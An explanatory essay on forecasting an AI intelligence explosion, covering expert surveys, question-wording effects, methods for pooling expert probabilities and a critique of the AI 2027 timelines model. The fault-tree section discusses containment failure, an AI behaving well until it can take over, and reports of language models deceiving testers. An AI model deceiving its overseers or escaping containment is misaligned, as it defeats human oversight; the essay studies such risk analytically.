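Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions have stayed nearly identical. The surveys use a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

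In two of the questions, respondents assume that such AI exists at some point and estimate the probability of an event within two years and within 30 years of that date. The 2016 medians were as follows.

| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological improvement will "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result of machine intelligence | 20% | 80% |
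| There is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" | 10% | 50% |

Opinions varied widely. For the two-year period, the middle half of answers ranged from 5% to 50% for faster technology and from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines. Rating faster technology as more likely is consistent, because a huge number of cheap machines with human ability could speed up research without being vastly better than people.

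For the remaining question, respondents chose how likely an argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI", and that this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

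| Answer in 2016 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The median is therefore about 40%, twice the median for a tenfold speed-up within two years. The longer period explains part of the difference. The word "could" may explain some of the rest, because a person can accept that a feedback loop could have this effect and still expect a shortage of computing power to prevent it. A modeller who wants the probability of an acceleration should use the questions about what will happen.

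The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a report on the 2024 survey, summarises the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, the median probability of a catastrophe from AI doubled to 10% from the 2023 survey. A higher probability of catastrophe doesn't imply a higher probability of acceleration, since slow progress can also end badly. The survey report came out in 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, almost a year before the start of the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic.

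### The same future in different words

The largest known wording effect concerns two milestones that ought to arrive at about the same time. In 2016, one group of researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone.

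| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years away | 122 years away | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and her co-authors assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap in their answers. Those who considered occupations first gave dates for four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task". People in Tversky and Koehler's experiments similarly gave different probabilities for an event when its description changed.

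The answers about AI researchers are especially hard to use in a model of self-improvement because they conflict with the answers about all tasks. Respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to be automatable only in 124. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 30 years for every task and 109 for AI researchers. Depending on which answer a modeller uses, AI research becomes fully automatable as early as the 2040s or as late as the next century.

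Definitions also get mixed up when later work reports the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap correctly but describes the earlier milestone with Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which requires only typical human performance in most jobs. Anyone who relies on that description would attach the 2047 forecast to the wrong event.

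Even for a single milestone, the form of the question affects the forecast. Experts can be asked for the year by which an event has, say, a 50% chance of having happened (a fixed-probability question) or for the chance that it happens by a given year (a fixed-year question). Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, but in a 2017 summary of her results Grace reported that the two forms produced different curves. Researchers gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, but when asked how likely it was within 40 years, they gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues found such differences in all their forecasting questions. They averaged the two forms because earlier research didn't show which is more accurate.

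A modeller who keeps only one form therefore makes a substantive choice without evidence for it. In Nielsen's chain, lowering the estimate for human-level AI from 50% to 30% reduces the final probability by two-fifths.

How analysts combine experts' answers can matter as much as how they ask for them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations separately and found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a reanalysis that treats the two questions as one. In the reanalysis, the median expert gives automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, while a quarter of the experts give it 1% or less by 2048.

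A survey can also measure something other than what its summary reports. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters, and announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would give rapid progress a probability of zero, but would still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid.

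### Experts on an event nobody has seen

Nobody has experience of an intelligence explosion, so people with different kinds of knowledge can all claim to be experts. AI researchers know how research works now, economists know what has limited growth in the past, and chip engineers know how fast factories can expand. An AI researcher who predicts tenfold growth in world technology is mostly working outside their own field.

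Even within AI, forecasts depend on which experts are asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unpublished systems and know how much of their own work AI already does. But they may have joined these companies because they expected rapid progress, and many would profit from it. In Grace's 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia, so its medians mostly reflect academics' views.

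Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A model can't use that proportion as the probability of the risk, because a researcher could consider a risk severe and urgent whether they thought it 5% or 50% likely.

In a 2016 survey, researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive varied with the region where they had studied, but not with seniority or citations, the usual signs of expertise. Differences in knowledge of AI don't easily explain the 44-year gap between those who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America, since many of the Asian respondents were working elsewhere by then. The gap probably has more to do with general attitudes to technology.

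People also choose whether to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example. Before the event, an audience at Harvard University gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with an average of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event on a subject are likely to take it seriously.

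The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of about 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. In 2016, half of respondents gave the explosion argument at least an even chance. If nothing were known about the 79% who did not respond, the share among everyone invited could be from 10.5% to 89.5%.

Other evidence makes the extremes of that range very unlikely. The invitations didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 in 2023. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit because they objected to what they read. In 2016, respondents and non-respondents had similar citation counts and seniority. In 2023, women were only about two-thirds as likely as average to respond, but they made up too small a share of the researchers to change the totals much.

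AI Impacts also checked whether people worried about AI had pushed the results up. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or a similar disaster a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is strong evidence on the extinction question but weaker evidence on an intelligence explosion, a more technical idea that people might judge differently after studying the arguments.

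### Which inputs a survey can supply

A survey can provide a rough distribution for the arrival date of human-level AI and a rough probability that an acceleration follows. Experts' answers vary widely, which is a reason for modellers to avoid narrow inputs. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30%.

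Surveys are much less suitable for estimating the returns to software research, r, or the distance to the limits of software. Few respondents have thought about r, and one sentence can't explain it. It is better to ask about things they have seen and calculate r or the bottleneck from their answers. For example, the researchers interviewed for AI 2027 estimated how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of the computing power. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly studies the feedback loop through forecasts of visible consequences, such as hiring and data centre construction.

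A model must also specify how its inputs depend on each other, and large surveys provide little data on this. AI Impacts shows most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents, chosen at random. If two questions each go to 10% of the 2,778 respondents, only about 28 people see both.

Without both answers from each expert, a modeller may multiply the median answers, which can misstate the experts' median probability that both events will happen. Suppose three experts put the probability of human-level AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of an intelligence explosion after it at 10%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But the experts' own probabilities that both events will happen are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The modeller can avoid this error only by asking each expert both questions and multiplying that person's answers before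 combining results across experts.

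## Combining experts who disagree

A modeller who consults several experts has to combine their answers into one input. This is easy when the answers are close, but estimates about a singularity can differ by a factor of 50 or 1,000. Suppose a sceptic gives explosive growth this century a probability of 1% and an enthusiast gives it 50%. The modeller should first check that both mean the same event, since different definitions or dates alone can produce a gap this large. If the gap remains, the formula used to combine the two numbers can greatly change the result, so a careful modeller also runs the model with each expert's number separately and reports both results.

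### Two kinds of average

The linear opinion pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, 1% and 50% give 25.5%.

The other common formula uses the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and the enthusiast's are 1 to 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(0.0101 × 1), or 0.1005, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

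| Sceptic | Enthusiast | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 29% |
| 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |

The linear pool assumes that one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who knows nothing about the subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be the right one, the rules of probability give the plain average, 5.5%. The linear pool suits experts who use incompatible models, for example if one thinks research labour can replace computing power and the other thinks it can't.

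The geometric mean suits experts who have each weighed all the arguments and agree on how strong any new evidence is. Suppose an AI does something that is ten times as likely if explosive growth is coming. Both experts multiply their odds by ten, so the sceptic moves from 1% to 9% and the enthusiast from 50% to 91%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 50%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by ten. With the linear pool, it matters whether the pooling or the updating comes first. Averaging the new probabilities gives 50%, but updating the old average of 25.5% gives 77%. If one of the two experts is right, 77% is the correct answer, because the evidence also makes it more likely that the enthusiast is right, so the two should no longer have equal weight.

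The geometric mean is inconsistent in a different way, because its result can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose one expert gives a singularity a 40% chance in the first half of the century and 10% in the second, and another gives 10% and 40%. Both think there is a 50% chance that it happens at all, and pooling those overall chances gives 50%. But pooling the three outcomes (first half, second half, never) separately and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives only a 44% chance of a singularity. The linear pool gives 50% with both methods.

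The best-known evidence for the geometric mean is a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which found it more accurate than the average or the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean also had a lower average error score than the plain average (0.130 against 0.138), but giving recent forecasts more weight improved the plain average even more, to 0.122. These were everyday questions with many forecasters each, so the results are of little help in choosing a formula when one expert gives 50% and another gives one in a million.

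In that case the modeller has to judge why the sceptic's probability is so small. If the sceptic knows of a physical limit that rules out explosive growth, the linear pool gives that knowledge too little weight. If the sceptic has multiplied too many doubtful steps together, the geometric mean lets one person's mistake pull the result far down. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answer. The choice of method can also change a decision. A precaution that costs 15% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at the linear pool's 25.5%, but not at the geometric mean's 9%.

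### Experts who share their sources

Either formula gives 30% when two experts both say 30%, but the right answer depends on how they reached that figure. Suppose both started at 10% and moved to 30% after seeing some evidence. If they saw the same evidence, the answer is still 30%, but if each saw independent evidence, Bayes' theorem gives 62%. Some forecasters therefore "extremise" a pool by raising its odds to a power greater than one, which only makes sense if the experts have different evidence.

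Experts on AI often base their forecasts on the same few reports and measurements, such as METR's time horizons, so their forecasts aren't independent. Suppose nine experts give a singularity a 50% chance because they all trust one simulation, and a tenth gives it 1%. The linear pool, or average, of the ten forecasts is 45%. If the nine count as a single source, it is 25.5%. A modeller can find such groups by asking experts for their main reasons as well as their probabilities.

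### Weighting experts by test questions

Weighting experts equally gives a careless forecaster as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity, including the test quantities, whose true values the modeller knows and the experts don't.

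If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores 0.97. One with five in each group, whose 90% ranges missed half the time, scores 0.00014. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even if the second expert scored three times as high for narrowness, the first would get more than 2,000 times the weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and a linear pool combines the rest.

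Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in 2017 on 33 professional studies. It beat equal weighting in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights, which is weak evidence. They then set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weighting still won in 26 studies, but its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its calibration on the new questions was slightly worse than that of equal weighting. This is a drawback for a model whose most important outcomes lie in the tails.

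Good test questions are also hard to find for a singularity, because they need known answers and nobody knows the returns to software research under full automation or the distance to the limits of software. The nearest substitutes are short-term forecasts about AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The median expert expected 33%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60%, and Cooke's method would give more weight to forecasters like them.

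But GPT-5.2 solved only five of the 15 problems, and someone might have guessed high out of general enthusiasm for AI. Asking about 20 different benchmarks wouldn't solve this, because a single cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can raise all the scores together, while Cooke's calibration score treats the questions as 20 separate tests. Skill at forecasting next year's benchmarks might also have little to do with skill at judging whether progress would keep accelerating after people stopped doing the research.

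### A fault tree for two opposing views

A modeller can put the experts' disagreement into the model instead of averaging their final answers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, which is a suitable structure for this. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The failure is at the top, and each level below shows which events must combine to cause the one above.

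In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires a superintelligence that can overpower humanity and that acts unsafely. The first of these has three conditions:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- someone builds an AI that can start the process
- attempts to contain it fail

Unsafe action has three more:

- people fail to give the AI safe goals
- it doesn't develop safe goals by itself
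- nothing deters it

All six must hold, so the probability of catastrophe is their product. Barrett and Baum entered no numbers.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the tree to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about three of the conditions.

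Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about containment. Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learns to deceive people.

**Goals that people give the AI.** Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to build into a machine. Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder for a machine to learn than other complicated concepts.

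Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, since changing them would make the original goals harder to achieve. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might arrive at similar values, which may or may not suit people.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% |
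| The AI doesn't develop safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | |

Baum and colleagues estimated these numbers themselves from the two men's writings, and chose the weights according to how convincing they found each argument. Their weights give 25%, compared with 26% for equal weights.

The two products differ by a factor of 5.1, which is 1.2 × 2.25 × 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, the goals people give the AI account for half of the disagreement, the goals it develops for 39%, and containment for 11%. This breakdown is useful because some of the weights need revising. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view of containment a weight of only 10%, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were nowhere near able to deceive people. Since 2024, researchers have caught language models deceiving their testers in experiments. But even if Bostrom is completely right about containment, the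 result rises only from 25% to 30%.

Combining views condition by condition also allows mixtures that neither man holds. Weighting the two men equally on each condition gives 26%, while averaging their final answers gives 31%. The 26% figure is right for someone who thinks either man could be right about each condition separately, and the 31% figure for someone who thinks one of them is right about everything.

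The first two conditions are the important ones for the probability of a singularity, and Baum and colleagues set both to 1, along with deterrence. They say they had no justification for this, and suspect that the second condition, that someone builds an AI that can start the process, is far from certain. Giving it a probability of 30% would reduce the result from 25% to about 8%. A fault tree for a singularity would need to split these two conditions further, for example into full automation of AI research, an r above 1 and a distant limit, and collect the opposing views on each.

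Experts can also give similar forecasts for different reasons. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected data centres to expand quickly because of a financial bubble, while others expected AI systems to earn enough to pay for the expansion. Averaging their forecasts would obscure this difference. *Why They Disagree* (2025) therefore breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of premises. In one pair of opposing chains, both sides consider human extinction unacceptable and mostly accept the same current facts, but they disagree about matters such as whether gradual improvement can keep AI safe.

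### When differences between people become uncertainty

Carlsmith had multiplied single probabilities for the six premises of his argument. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), the blogger Froolow instead collected many people's probabilities for such premises, drew answers at random, multiplied them and repeated this thousands of times. Most of the products were small and a few were large. Froolow's headline figure, a geometric mean, was a risk of about 1.6%, far below what many people in the field believed.

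For example, suppose a forecast multiplies the probabilities of three steps, and half of the respondents give each step 90% while the other half give it 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. Drawing one answer at random for each step and multiplying the three gives 73% in one case out of eight, 8.1% in three, 0.9% in three and 0.1% in one. The average of these products is also 12.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of only about 3%.

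The lower figure in this example comes entirely from using the geometric mean, since the spread of opinion doesn't lower the average. For a single event, the average is usually the right choice. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a coin has a 10% or a 90% chance of landing heads should bet on the next toss as if the chance were 50%.

Froolow borrowed the idea from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why nobody has found aliens. The width of the uncertainty does matter in that problem. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain 100 other civilisations or none, the average of 50 makes their existence seem certain, even though there is a 50% chance that there are none. The AI question concerns one event, and its probability is already an average over everything the forecaster is unsure about.

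A second objection is that random draws combine different people's answers, which breaks the link between one person's answers to successive steps. The table shows the example's result if the same people give the high answers at every step.

| Treatment of the answers | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each step from a random respondent | 12.5% | 3% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together | 36.5% | 5% |

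Disagreement between people differs from one person's doubt. A respondent who answers 90% may be quite sure that 10% is wrong, and may have a good argument. Adding more respondents changes the distribution depending on who replies, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A simulation like Froolow's describes well how much opinions vary, but treating it as a description of the world requires assuming that the true answer is equally likely to be any of the answers given.

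*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that analysts needn't ask for a single probability, and recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty. When experts differ by a factor of 50, reporting a range of 1% to 50% is often more honest than reporting 25.5% or 9%, and the range is enough for any decision that would be the same at 1% as at 50%.

### The tournament of 2022

If discussion led experts to agree, pooling their forecasts might be unnecessary. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in an online tournament on threats to humanity, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

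The two groups barely moved towards each other. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% probability to human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe from AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

One question closer to a singularity was whether world output in some year before 2100 would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%, half the growth that Davidson calls explosive. The median probability was 2.75% among the 34 superforecasters who answered and 16.9% among ten experts. The five AI specialists among those experts had a median of 25%. But when the institute asked more people after the tournament, 23 AI specialists had a median of 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect which few specialists answered.

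In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A linear pool of these medians gives 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, the medians were 40% and 30%. A large part of the dispute was therefore about how fast things will change, which also divides people over a singularity. Similarly, in METR's pilot survey, most of the gap between the two small groups disappeared once both assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers.

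### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute has surveyed a larger panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts and first results. On average, the experts gave 23% to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and 28% to "slow" progress, close to a plateau. These figures are forecasts of how the panel will vote, not probabilities, and the institute has since corrected its wording. It reports averages here because the averages for slow, moderate and rapid progress add up to 100%, while medians might not.

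By spring 2026 the panel expected somewhat more from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave AI a 24% chance of mattering as much by 2040 as agriculture did, and an 11% chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans, the survey's closest outcome to a singularity. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. The experts' combined probability for the two levels was 35%, up from 32% in 2025.

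The same survey asked about an AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at most of the desk work in every occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, previously the more sceptical group, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

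Most of the disagreement is now between individuals. To measure it, Murphy and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts into the average expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts. For example, if one forecaster expects 3% growth and another expects 5%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point, each part has a variance of 1, which is half of the total. Across all the panel's suitable questions, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and the differences between them for 51%. A modeller who used only a typical expert's distribution would leave out about half of the variance.

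Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain the largest disagreements about risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That is a factor of five, so two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 must also disagree about what rapid progress would do.

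The Forecasting Research Institute found the same for economic growth in its separate survey of economists. About 84% of the variance in their forecasts of American growth for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. So a model that defines a singularity by economic growth should represent opposing views of the economy as well as of AI. These shares may not hold for the most extreme outcomes, such as growth of 30% a year, because the institute counted any growth above 10% as 10% to stop a few forecasts from dominating the variance.

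## Checking a model's assumptions and sensitivity

A modeller can find many faults in a model long before its forecasts can be checked. Carefully pooling expert opinions is of little use if the program that combines them contains a mistake or its equations allow only one kind of future.

### Code and arithmetic

Calculation errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, and that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, largely from rounding and copying. The paper treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation as reasonable. At that rate, a program with 300 such steps has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake.

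The timelines model for AI 2027 had about 300 lines of code and contained a mistake. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and ran part of the model backwards. The model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters thought AI tools had sped up research by only 3% to 30%.

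The cause was the rule for estimating how much AI speeds up research between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates had the speed-up rising from 1.1 to 8.5 over that period. The program multiplied the speed-up by the same factor for each equal step of progress, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, at the halfway point. Extended back before 2025, the rule gives speed-ups that fall below 1, which would mean AI slowed research down. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the speed-up above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway value is then 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, and no earlier value falls below 1. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, this correction makes the median arrival date nine months later.

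A model's code can also differ from its published description. The write-up presented a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI on machine-learning research tasks. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve, because the forecasters had entered their own date ranges. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed those ranges, and they clarified the text. titotal also corrected an earlier claim that the write-up left out the date ranges.

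### The whole and its parts

Another check is to estimate the final probability directly and compare it with the model's result. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI research is fully automated by 2050, a 50% chance of a later acceleration if it is, and a 40% chance that any such acceleration is large enough to count as a singularity. The product is 12%, but her direct estimate of the overall probability is 30%.

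The Uncertain Future told its users that if two such figures differ wildly, at least one must be wrong. She may have combined the steps badly in her head, in which case the 12% is better. Or her direct estimate may include something the steps leave out, such as a singularity that doesn't require full automation. To narrow this down, she can work out what probabilities the steps would need to match her direct estimate of 30%. If the first two stay the same, the last would have to be 100%. If she can't believe that, she should either lower her direct estimate or add the missing route to the model.

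Agreement between the direct estimate and the model's output is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can adjust the inputs until they like the answer. Lifland wrote in a comment on titotal's post that he had tried not to do this but probably did to some extent. It therefore helps to write down the direct estimate before running the model.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo reported that the new AI Futures Model gave later dates than his intuition did. He mostly followed the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. By August 2026, his forecast for the Automated Coder was about two years earlier than before, so his intuition may have reflected information missing from the model.

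The inputs should also agree with one another. In one part of the AI 2027 model, the forecasters assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months. titotal pointed out that by then, under the model's own accelerating curve, the doubling time would have fallen to little more than one month.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when an input or assumption changes. The simplest method is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their best-guess values. This is easy to understand but can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

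Suppose a company's research pace is the number of experiments it completes each month. Researchers have to prepare each experiment and chips have to run it, so the pace is the smaller of two numbers: how many experiments the researchers can prepare in a month and how many the chips can run.

| Change | Can prepare | Can run | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten times the research labour | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
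| Ten times the chips | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If research speeds up only when both inputs increase tenfold, changing one at a time suggests that neither matters. A Monte Carlo simulation that varies both can reveal their effect. If each tenfold increase has a 30% chance and the two are independent, research becomes ten times as fast in 9% of runs. When the modeller sorts the runs by one input, labour, 30% of those with ten times the labour have the faster pace and none of the others do, which shows that labour matters.

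A sensitivity result holds only for the range of values the modeller tried. AI 2027 reported that changing the highest achievable RE-Bench score didn't affect its forecast much. It had tried values around 1.75 to 2.25, all above the 1.5 that AI had to reach in the forecast. As titotal noted, AI would never reach 1.5 if the maximum were 1.4. The forecasters defended their range as a reasonable estimate of the best possible score, but added that their statement applied only within it. Davidson and Houlden's results for the most extreme explosions likewise changed noticeably when they widened a range.

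The result of a sensitivity check also depends on which output is compared. When titotal compared Lifland's simulation with and without the speed-up from AI research tools, the most likely arrival date stayed about the same, but the median was four years later without the speed-up.

### The curve in the AI 2027 model

Varying a model's inputs doesn't test its equations. A simulation can draw 10,000 different doubling times and still hold the doubling time constant within each run. With every input at its median, and without counting any help from AI, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The model used different types of curve in different runs to account for this uncertainty, and Lifland gave the faster-than-exponential curve a weight of 45%.

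titotal's main objection was to that curve. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes without any help from AI to reach 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work.

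| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 17 years | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, moving an AI's starting point back by a factor of 60 billion delays its arrival by only 16 months. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting point, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, however, so the change did affect the overall results.

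The modellers replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds should also have a much longer doubling time. For the doubling time to fall to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the first doubling must take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes takes about 160 years. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the example also shows that changing one input at a time can create combinations the modeller never considered possible.

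The original model fixed each doubling of the time horizon at 10% shorter than the last, with no uncertainty and no justification for the figure. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 20%, after 22.5 months. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

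### The authors' defence and corrections

The main argument for the curve is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. To get there from a finite horizon with a finite amount of progress, growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. A second argument is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns these skills should improve at many long tasks at once.

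titotal asked what could cause such rapid improvement in practice. With the median inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, too little time for much new computing power or data. The argument from infinite horizons also doesn't show that growth speeds up between hours and months, the range that matters most for the forecast. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of different doublings without first checking what his answers implied. At shorter lengths they implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, and at longer lengths about 30%. No single percentage matches both, but he found no better curve of similar simplicity.

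Rejecting the curve completely doesn't rule out an early date. *The practical value of flawed models* set the curve's probability to about zero in a trial of the code. Even with that setting, Lifland calculated, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be above 10% if his other assumptions were right.

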